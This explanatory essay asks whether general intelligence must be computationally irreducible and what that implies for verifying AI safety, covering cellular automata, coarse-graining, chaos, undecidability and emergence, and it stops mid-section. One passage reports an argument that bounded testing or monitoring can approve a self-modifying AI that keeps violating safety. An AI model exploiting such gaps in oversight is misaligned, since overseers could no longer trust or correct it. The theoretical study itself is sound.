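# Does general intelligence require computational irreducibility, and what would that mean for verification?

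## The two claims in the question

Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could guarantee that a machine with general intelligence is safe. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a 2005 post to a mailing list on advanced AI, Richard Loosemore wrote that if working general AI is "Complex", meaning that nobody can derive its overall behaviour from the rules for its parts, then guarantees of its friendliness are impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised a similar worry in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), based on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less computation than running it. Nobody can foresee what such a program will do without running it, which Yampolskiy regards as a difficulty for anyone who wants to verify or control an intelligent system.

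The question contains two claims, and either can be true without the other. The *necessity claim* is that every generally intelligent system must be computationally irreducible or a complex system. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall regularities are hard or impossible to derive from the rules for those parts. The *consequence claim* is that nobody can verify that a system of either kind is safe.

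A chess program shows how irreducibility and proof can coexist. A strong program searches millions of positions before it moves, and in a difficult position nobody can predict its move without doing a comparable search. Its programmer can still prove, without predicting the game, that it will never play an illegal move, as long as its last step checks the chosen move against a list of legal moves and rejects any move not on the list. Computer scientists call this kind of statement an *invariant*, meaning that it holds at every step whatever path the program takes. But legality is far easier to define than safety, and an irreducible mind might do harm in ways that no simple last check would catch.

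The reverse combination is also possible. Perhaps some minds could be simple enough to predict, while nothing could be proved about the irreducible ones; safety would then depend on which kind engineers build. Some arguments for unverifiability do not rely on irreducibility. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm (an exact, finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out) can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and with a practical amount of computing. One main premise is Rice's theorem of 1953: no single algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program. Gumbau Mezquita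 concedes this for a fixed system at a single instant, and applies the stronger conclusion only to systems that keep rewriting themselves.

The necessity claim covers every possible general intelligence, so it is hard to support with examples. Even if neuroscientists showed that the human brain is irreducible, an engineer might still build a general intelligence that is not. A single generally intelligent system with a *shortcut*, a method of finding its later states with much less work than running every step, would refute the claim. For practical purposes, it may matter more whether the systems people build are irreducible.

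### General intelligence

General intelligence means competence across most of the tasks that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores a system on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and vision, but does not count physical skills. The tests are adapted from those that psychologists use on people.

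This definition describes what a system can do, not how it works inside, so the necessity claim, if true, would be a discovery about minds. Other definitions settle part of the dispute in advance. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as general only if it is capable of open-ended self-modification. By that standard, a machine that equalled an educated adult on every test would be narrow if its program no longer changed.

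The dispute now concerns existing machines. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Levine set a model to check a list of open problems, and in July 2026 it found a gap in the published proof of a theorem in mathematical logic and proposed a repair. The theorem's author then corrected its hypothesis.

### Neural networks and interpretability

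According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), current general-purpose AI systems are based on neural networks, mathematical structures of interconnected nodes inspired by the brain. A network calculates in stages, called *layers*. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, computes σ(Wx + b) and passes the result on. Here W is a table of numbers, b is another list, and σ is a simple fixed function applied to each entry, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Using that function, a node that receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and an added constant of 1, computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and passes on 0. The entries of W and b are the network's *weights*, and the largest networks have trillions of them. The numbers passed between layers are the *activations*, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

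Developers set a network's weights by *training* rather than by hand. Training measures the network's error on a set of examples as a single number, the loss L, and shifts the weights w slightly in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. A language model, the kind of network behind chat systems, learns by predicting the next word or word-fragment of a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word or fragment that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After many such steps, the developers have a working system whose contents they did not write. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

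*Interpretability* is the study of what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that deals with internal computations, test their guesses by intervening. If a node is active whenever the text contains the word "blue", and forcing its activation up or down moves the output towards or away from blue things, they have grounds for saying that the node represents blue. Such experiments are much harder on a brain. Barez and colleagues observe that anyone who has the model can readily measure or alter a network's internal states. Engineers with that access therefore know the parts of a network completely, but they lack a way to get from the parts to the behaviour, and there could be more than one reason for this.

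### Three meanings of "cannot be derived from its parts"

In the sense that Yampolskiy took from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, the obstacle to prediction is the amount of work. Someone who wants to know what the system will do must run it or run a *simulation*, a step-by-step imitation on a computer that takes about as many steps. For example, suppose a scrambling function of the kind that protects stored passwords is applied to its own output a billion times. Cryptographers know of no way to reach the billionth result without computing the ones before it. This limits forecasting, but the process remains intelligible because the program fits on a few pages and a student can follow every line.

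Loosemore instead described regularities in a whole system that do not appear to follow from the local rules by "any form of analytic mathematics", that is, by a chain of equations from the parts to the pattern. A process can lack a neat formula and still have a shortcut. For example, no formula made of ordinary functions gives the position of a single planet on an elliptical orbit round its star at a chosen time, but a few rounds of approximation will find it for a date a million years away, without following the planet round each orbit. The lack of an analytic derivation is mostly a problem for designers, who want to choose the parts to produce a particular whole.

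A third group of writers mean that no explanation would be short enough for a person to grasp. *AI and World Models* (2026) claims that any theory of a large neural network would be "a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts" that depends on billions of weights, and that neither future engineers nor a superintelligence could get round this. A telephone directory is similar. Looking up a number takes seconds, so prediction is easy, but nothing much shorter than the directory will account for its contents. Whether a trained network resembles a directory is an empirical question, and counting its weights does not settle it, because a long description may have a short equivalent that nobody has found. Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They cite work suggesting that some computations inside networks may have no faithful description in ordinary language, and they list many failures of current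 methods, but they regard these as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". Human understanding is also not the only route to a guarantee, since a computer can check a proof far too long for anyone to read.

### Verification, testing and assurance

The consequence claim depends heavily on what "verify" means. *Verification* in the strict sense is proof that a system meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, for every input the specification covers. *Testing* means running the system on some inputs and checking the outputs. Usage varies, however. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on code written by AI, treats testing as a weak form of verification that covers finitely many inputs, whereas a proof covers all possible inputs.

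Computer scientists have long discussed the gap between the two. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he allowed exceptions, since trying every input is a proof if a function has a finite set of them. That seldom helps in practice. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Barez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

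Proof works for some software that lives depend on. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, gives several examples. On a driverless Paris metro line that opened in October 1998, proof entirely replaced unit testing, and the developers report no faults since. Another system advises crews whether a helicopter can land safely on a moving warship. Its builders carried out roughly 150 proofs on the specification and 9,000 on the code, and found proof more efficient at catching faults than the tests they also ran.

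The helicopter program's developers designed it to be proved correct, and they could specify exactly what it had to do. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that, because of a wrong specification, delivers a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. The problem is harder for a general-purpose AI because nobody has an exact statement of what "safe" means across everything the system might do.

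Engineers also have no method that could determine whether the statement holds for a large network, even if someone supplied it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, and adds that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how the most capable systems behave. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still found a clear gap between explaining a network's mechanisms and guaranteeing its safety. This is evidence about current methods. The consequence claim, that no future method could succeed, is much stronger.

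*Assurance* is the broadest of these terms and covers all justified grounds for confidence in a system, including proof, test results and restrictions on its use. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also covers probabilistic guarantees and run-time monitoring, in which software checks a deployed system's behavior against stated safety properties. Loosemore ruled out only the strongest kind of assurance, absolute guarantees. He called the search for them a waste of time and treated "Other indications of Friendliness" as a different matter. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that any bounded scheme of testing, inspection or monitoring that does not reject correct evidence will approve some self-modifying system at every stage while that system persistently violates the safety property. The argument establishes that such a system is possible, but not how likely engineers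 are to build one.

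## What computational irreducibility is

The standard examples of irreducibility are cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells update simultaneously, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In the *elementary* automata, the cells form a single line, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and the rule depends only on the cell and the neighbour on either side. There are eight ways to colour three cells, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight assigned colours as a binary number.

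### Rules 90 and 30

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is nearly as short: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). Here OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. From a single black cell, the two rules produce these first five rows:

```
 Rule 90       Rule 30
000010000     000010000
000101000     000111000
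001000100     001100100
010101010     011011110
100000001     110010001
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each new cell is 1 if the sum of the two cells diagonally above it is odd, and 0 if it is even. Pascal's triangle is built by the same addition, so at step t the cells in every second position, starting from the left edge, are the binomial coefficients C(t, 0), C(t, 1), …, C(t, t) modulo 2. The cells between them are white. At step 3 the coefficients are 1, 3, 3, 1, all odd, which gives four black cells. At step 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and only the two ends are odd.

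A theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes larger steps just as easy to work out. C(t, k) is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has ones only in places where t has ones. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which has six ones. For C(1000, k) to be odd, k can have either digit in those six places but must have 0 in the other four, so step 1,000 has 2⁶ = 64 black cells. Running the automaton that far takes about a million cell updates, whereas finding the colour of one cell only requires comparing ten binary digits.

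Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30, so the only known way to get the millionth cell of its centre column is essentially to run the rule. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the billion cells that Wolfram's team has computed look like the tosses of a fair coin.

### Wolfram's principle

Wolfram set out the general idea of computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). To predict a computationally irreducible system, even someone who knows its rules and starting state exactly must do about as much computation as the system does. Scientists had usually assumed, he wrote, that finding a system's exact rules would make it fairly easy to predict. Chaos differs from irreducibility because it limits prediction through imperfect knowledge of the starting state. Wolfram suspected that most behaviour that looks complex is irreducible, in nature as well as in automata, and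 concluded that almost none of it can have an easy theory.

Wolfram's reason was a broader conjecture, the *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. The most sophisticated systems are *universal*, meaning that they can carry out any computation from a suitable starting state, as an ordinary computer does when someone loads a program. Matthew Cook proved that one elementary automaton, Rule 110, is universal. If the principle is right, a physicist with a computer is no more sophisticated than the system under study, and Wolfram inferred that the physicist cannot in general predict the system's behaviour faster than the system produces it.

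Universality alone doesn't justify that inference, because it concerns what a system can compute, not how efficiently. Rule 110 could imitate Rule 90 from a suitable starting row, and anyone who recognised the imitation could use the binomial shortcut. Some histories of a universal system can therefore be easy to predict.

Wolfram allowed for "pockets of reducibility", partial shortcuts within an irreducible system. He added, in the text at Wolfram Science, that nobody can know in advance how far they will go in a particular case, so it is always worth looking for them. In Rule 30, for example, the cell just inside the right-hand edge alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 from step 1 onwards, because the edge cell is always black and the rule therefore flips its inner neighbour at each step. That cell is therefore white at step 1,000,000. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an independent website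 about unsolved problems, explains that every diagonal parallel to this edge repeats with a period that is a power of two. But the periods grow quickly, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre column, which is the one that interests Wolfram, lies n diagonals in from the edge at step n, so this regularity does not help predict it.

### A formal definition

It is hard to define exactly what "you can only find out by running it" means. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) examines several attempts before proposing a definition. The naive definition calls an automaton irreducible if the only way to reach Eₙ, its row at step n, is to pass through E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ₋₁. Taken literally, this is too strict. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white exchanged and restore the colours only in the last row. It would never produce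 Rule 30's intermediate rows, so Rule 30 would not count as irreducible, even though the program saved no work.

A definition based on speed alone has other difficulties. For any single row, the fastest program simply prints a stored answer, so the definition must require one program that works for every n. Even then, trivial speed-ups are always available. Zwirn and Delahaye use Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on one or more tapes. By a standard theorem, if a machine takes f(n) steps, another can do the same job in εf(n) + n steps, for any positive ε, however small. The faster machine packs many old symbols into each new one and handles them together. A machine a thousand times faster may therefore be doing the same work with more symbols per step, so a useful definition has to ignore constant factors.

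The number of steps also depends on the machine. A machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to l² to check whether a word of length l is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to l. For elementary automata, Zwirn and Delahaye's one-tape simulation takes about n³ steps to reach row n, and their two-tape simulation takes about n². If a predictor runs on one kind of machine and the simulation on another, the predictor could therefore look like a shortcut only because the machines differ.

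Zwirn and Delahaye also tried measuring the rows themselves, for example by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. But an entirely predictable automaton, which adds one black cell at each end of a black bar, also produces rows whose complexity grows with n. They concluded that irreducibility lies in how successive states are related and cannot be determined from any single state.

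Their definition has three parts:

- A *step-by-step machine* computes Eₙ for every n and writes E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ₋₁ in order on the way. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.
- An *approximation* of a step-by-step machine writes intermediate results r₁, r₂, … in order, and one fixed program P can convert each rᵢ into Eᵢ. The conversion must be cheap, with a cost that becomes negligible beside T(n)/n, the average cost of one step of the simulation.
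- The automaton is *computationally irreducible* if every machine that computes Eₙ for all n is an approximation of this kind.

The photographic negative is no longer a problem, because its rows convert quickly into the real ones. The definition also implies the limit on speed that Wolfram wanted. Any machine that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton must be an approximation, so we can modify it to pause at each rᵢ, convert rᵢ to Eᵢ, record the result and continue. The modified machine is a step-by-step machine, and the n conversions add only a negligible amount to T(n). The original therefore cannot be substantially faster than the best step-by-step machine.

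Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised details of the definition. The conversion may now take up to a constant multiple of the time for an average step, because a stricter limit could leave too little time even to write out a row of 2n + 1 cells. Zwirn also distinguished *strongly irreducible* functions, which have no shortcut for any n, from irreducible ones, which have none for infinitely many n. For example, a sequence that is 1 at every even n and takes the next value of a strongly irreducible function at every odd n is irreducible but not strongly irreducible, because half of its values are trivial and the rest remain hard. The revised definition covers only functions that have a fastest program, up to constant factors. This excludes some artificially constructed problems, for which every program has a much faster alternative.

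### What is proved and what is conjectured

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. By the *time hierarchy theorem*, a computer can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. For instance, some problems with an input of length n can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program as input, runs that program on its own text for up to n² steps, and outputs the opposite answer. If a program q always gave the same answers as D within n² steps, then D, given the text of q, would run q to the end and output the opposite of its answer, so no such q can exist. D takes slightly more than n² steps because simulating another program adds overhead.

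Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no general-purpose method can predict an arbitrary program's result much faster than running the program, because no universal machine can be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. Since this limit concerns all programs together, it does not identify an ordinary program that resists prediction, and it leaves open whether Rule 30, started from one black cell, is such a program.

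Zwirn and Delahaye listed several candidates for irreducibility, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers, but had not proved that any of them is irreducible. Another of their candidates, 2ⁿ written in base 10, looks like a poor choice. Repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999 doublings, and Zwirn noted in 2013 that a machine computing 3ⁿ need not compute every lower power. If specialists can overlook such a familiar shortcut, the fact that a process looks irreducible is weak evidence that it is. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), likewise think that Wolfram's principle can be read as the claim that nobody knows a shortcut, which is weaker than the claim that none exists.

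In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, published on 1 October 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* listed all three as open in October 2026. The third question is about irreducibility. A "yes" would separate Rule 30 from Rule 90, where the work for one cell grows only with the number of digits in n. It would not rule out a very large shortcut, however, because running Rule 30 takes about n² updates and a faster method might need work proportional only to n.

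Using many processors at once might provide another kind of shortcut. The relevant open problem is whether P equals NC. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n. NC is the class of problems that parallel processors, numbering at most a fixed power of n, can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log n. Running an elementary automaton for n steps from a row of n cells is a problem in P, so if P equalled NC, parallel computers could always finish such a run in far fewer than n rounds, although the total work might not fall. Researchers sometimes find fast parallel methods after decades of failure. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a June 2026 result that put a classic pairing problem in NC, settling a question open since the 1980s.

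P versus NC was apparently still unsolved in early December 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not mention it when he reviewed the latest AI proofs in complexity theory on 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). One of those proofs concerns the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Since the 1960s, the best known method had taken about n log n operations. OpenAI's models found one that takes roughly n times the square root of log n, and proved that no method of the same standard type can do substantially better. A faster method existed even though nobody had found one in sixty years, and mathematicians can now get proofs of impossibility that had seemed out of reach.

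Experts disagree about how far this will go. Aaronson now expects a proof soon that P differs from NP, the most famous conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow doubts that he will live to see one, because it would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails. A proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut would be difficult for a similar reason, since it must also rule out methods that nobody has thought of.

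### Predicting the coarse picture

Physicists rarely want to know the exact state of every particle. For example, they predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. This is called *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and dropping the remaining detail. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) tested whether coarse-graining works for cellular automata, including those that seem irreducible.

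They grouped the cells into blocks of N neighbours and looked for a map P that replaces each block with a single coarse cell, losing information on the way. The coarse cells had to obey a rule of their own. If A is the original automaton and B the coarse one, then for every possible trio of neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂, x₃,

P(Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where Aᴺ means running A for N steps and keeping the middle block. In other words, running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the coarse system. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted no approximations. If two trios looked the same when blurred but led to different blurred results, the map failed.

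Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, yet some of its behaviour can be predicted without simulating each step. It makes a cell black when the three cells above are all black, or when exactly one of the outer two is black and the other two cells are white. Three adjacent black cells can therefore come only from five adjacent black cells in the row before, which can come only from seven, and so on. Now group the cells into blocks of three, and call a block black only if all its cells are black. After three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black at the start. This is Rule 128, under which black regions shrink from both ends. A solid stretch of 900 black cells in Rule 146 therefore disappears after 450 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do. Changing one cell elsewhere may alter the fine pattern without limit, but it affects this prediction only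 if it changes which blocks are solid black.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or black with white. A coarse rule can be as complicated as the rule it replaces, so coarse-graining doesn't always make a system easier to predict. One coarse version of Rule 110, for example, merges only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells and keeps the other 62 distinct, so it helps little with prediction. Physicists and philosophers nevertheless often cite the experiment as proof that irreducible systems can be predictable.

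Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded Rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal. It was their only example of such an elementary rule becoming predictable under a coarse description, and the prediction is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If the coarse description records only whether a block has that pattern, the answer is "no" everywhere after the first coarse step. Zwirn and Delahaye, who considered automata started from a single black cell, still listed Rule 110's irreducibility as unproved. Rule 146 gives a far more informative prediction, but nobody has shown that it is irreducible.

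Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves some entries of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that a cell keeps its state. Grouping the cells in pairs then gives a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes. The coarse cells represent three kinds of lasting structure and leave out the rest of the activity. These large-scale features can be predicted indefinitely far ahead, even though the automaton can perform any computation.

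The longer paper also offers evidence that coarse descriptions are common. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have one, compared with only about one in 16 million four-state rules picked at random. The likely reason is that the behaviour of a large block comes from repeating one short rule, so its table of outcomes has much more structure than a random table of the same size. In numerical experiments, the proportion of automata with a coarse description approached 100% as the blocks grew. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not prove that this holds in general, and many of the coarse descriptions they counted were trivial, recording only that some pattern never occurs.

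Larger blocks are hard to search. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign black or white to the possible blocks of seven, and checking them at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks the condition. The program searched every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven and found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six. Song and Grochow do not know how to prove that a list of coarse-grainings is complete, so a failed search does not show that a rule has none.

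Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility "is not the right way to measure complexity". Wolfram told the American Physical Society that Goldenfeld's work was a "nice, small paper". The two positions are compatible, since Wolfram's claim concerns the exact state and he had already allowed for partial shortcuts. *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), a philosophical analysis, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only at maximum precision. But an observer who accepts less precision still cannot choose freely what to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an automaton often has several valid coarse descriptions, but its rule determines which ones are valid. With Rule 146, an observer can forecast the solid black regions but may still have to run every step to find the state of a single cell between them.

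## How irreducibility differs from chaos, undecidability and emergence

Nobody can predict an irreducible process without doing about as much work as the process itself. Predictions can also fail for other reasons, such as imperfect measurements or the lack of any general method, and writers often conflate these difficulties. Israeli and Goldenfeld, for example, used "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably. But these difficulties have different remedies. Better measurements would improve a weather forecast, but they would not help anyone find the millionth row of Rule 30.

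### Chaos

In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow until they are large. More exactly, there is a fixed distance d such that, arbitrarily close to any starting point, there is another whose trajectory is at least d away from the first point's trajectory at some step. Standard definitions also require that, for any two small regions, some trajectory leads from the first to the second.

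A standard example is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.36, 0.9216, 0.2890 and so on. The map is chaotic, but there is a formula for its nth value:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

The reason is that each step doubles an angle. If x = sin²θ, then 1 − x = cos²θ, and the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ). So n steps multiply the angle by 2ⁿ.

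Doubling also explains the chaos. In *Smooth iterated maps*, Wolfram writes x as sin²(πu), so that each step replaces u with the fractional part of 2u. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the point. Digits too far to the right to matter at the start eventually reach the front. Finding x₁₀₀ to about ten binary digits therefore requires about 110 binary digits of u₀, or 33 decimal digits. Someone who knows u₀ to only ten decimal places can't usefully forecast x after about 33 steps.

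If the starting value is known exactly, the formula can save a lot of work. Suppose u₀ = 1/7, so that x₀ = sin²(π/7), or about 0.188. After n steps, u depends only on the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 7. From step 1, the remainders repeat 2, 4, 1, so the remainder at step 1,000,000 is 2, and x is sin²(2π/7), or about 0.611. With a hundred-digit number in place of 7, the cycle may be too long to list, but repeated squaring still finds the remainder in a few dozen multiplications. Exact iteration can take far more work. From x₀ = 1/8, the number of binary digits in x roughly doubles at each step and passes a billion by step 30.

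Cook (2013), in *exact chaos*, compares iterating the map with using the formula. The two methods always agree in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and each method produces different rounding errors. An ordinary computer number has 53 binary digits of precision, and the map loses about one per step, so by step 60 neither answer is reliable.

Such formulas are rare. In Wolfram Science's *[Reduced formulas in] continuous systems*, Wolfram gives others for multipliers of 2 and −2 in place of 4, but knows of no standard function that works for multipliers in general. The logistic map shows only that a chaotic system can have a shortcut.

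Rule 30 is hard to predict for the opposite reason, because a forecaster has perfect data and lacks only a faster method. It starts from a single black cell, so there is no measurement error, and according to Wolfram Science every run gives exactly the same result. Wolfram recounts in Wolfram Science's *Randomness in Class 3 Systems* that he at first assumed automata of this kind look random because they start from random rows, but later found that the randomness appears even from the simplest start.

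### Undecidability

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop.

Suppose a program H could always answer correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when run on its own text. D runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

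This argument depends on there being no time limit. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The colour of any cell in Rule 30 is decidable in the same way. The result of an irreducible process that runs for a fixed number of steps is therefore decidable, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

Undecidability in this sense requires an infinite family of cases, so a single unsolved problem is not undecidable either. For example, nobody knows whether the centre column of Rule 30 becomes periodic, but one of two short programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer.

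A system can also raise undecidable questions while much of its behaviour is easy to predict. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway invented in 1970, cells on a square grid are alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) notes that whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out is undecidable. Yet a *glider*, a pattern of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four generations on an otherwise empty grid, so after four million generations it will have moved exactly a million squares.

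Israeli and Goldenfeld equated irreducibility with undecidability because they were considering behaviour over unlimited time, where some questions about a universal automaton such as Rule 110 are undecidable.

When programs have a time limit, the obstacle to predicting them becomes computing time. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd about programs that must reach a decision within a time T. A general method can predict all their decisions, but it must sometimes take longer than T. Like the time hierarchy theorem, this argument limits only methods that cover every program.

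### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

By this measure, the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column are very simple. A program for them needs only the rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million binary digits long, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits. Wolfram Science accepts that Rule 30's sequence is not random under definitions that exclude anything a simple procedure can generate. Although the sequence is highly compressible, nobody knows how to find its last cell without essentially running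 the rule.

A stored record of the coin tosses is the reverse case. Like the telephone directory mentioned earlier, it has no description much shorter than itself, but anyone can look up the last toss immediately. For the same reason, the number of weights in a neural network does not show whether the network is irreducible.

### Weak emergence

A feature of a whole is *emergent*, in the broad sense, if it seems new and unpredictable to someone who knows the parts. Believers in *strong emergence* hold that such features do not follow from the parts. Zwirn attributes this view to British philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who thought that certain arrangements of parts create new forces. Zwirn writes that nobody defends it today. Some philosophers still argue, however, that conscious experience differs in kind from the activity of nerve cells. At the other extreme,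 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that a phenomenon is emergent only until scientists find a theory that explains it.

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed an intermediate notion, *weak emergence*, in which the behaviour of the whole follows entirely from the parts, but nobody can derive it except by simulating their interactions. *Setting the Demons Loose*, by the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, illustrates this with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω sets its speed, so we can calculate it without following every swing. No such formula exists for the ball in a pinball machine, and the only known way to find its position is to play or simulate the game.

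Bedau argued that if a process such as pinball is computationally irreducible, no future mathematician will find a shortcut for predicting it, because none exists. Weak emergence would then be a fact about the system and would not disappear as science advances. The philosopher Philippe Huneman added the condition that the whole must also show stable large-scale regularities.

Zwirn's own account has an objective part, irreducibility, and a subjective part, surprise. People feel surprise because they cannot run through a few thousand steps of an automaton in their heads. A being that could do so would not be surprised by those steps, but longer runs would still surprise it.

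Some of Zwirn's examples fit this account poorly. The glider is a good example of an emergent object because the rules of the Game of Life don't mention movement, but simulating four generations is enough to establish how it will move forever. Langton's ant walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, changes the square's colour and steps forward. From an all-white grid it wanders, apparently at random, for about 10,000 steps, and then builds a straight trail by repeating a cycle of 104 steps. Zwirn writes that a proof of the ant's irreducibility is still missing. But once the trail has begun, dividing the number of further steps by 104 is enough to find the ant's position, so there is a shortcut from this start. Since nobody has yet proved any function irreducible, the objective part of the account has no proven example.

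Other definitions of emergence do not rely on irreducibility. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) considers the map from a system's detailed state to its large-scale description. Some maps are short rules, such as taking an average. Others are little more than lists. A glider, for example, can hardly be defined more briefly than by specifying its cells. The difficulty of shortening such a description resembles high Kolmogorov complexity and is unrelated to running time.

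*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead defines emergence relative to the observer's computing power. A system is emergent if two observers find the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the one with less computing power has to learn increasingly more structure than the other. The stronger observer can run the rule, while the weaker one needs another description, perhaps using objects such as gliders. The paper gives experimental evidence from elementary automata but no proof that the Game of Life meets the definition.

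### Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. The argument has four steps:

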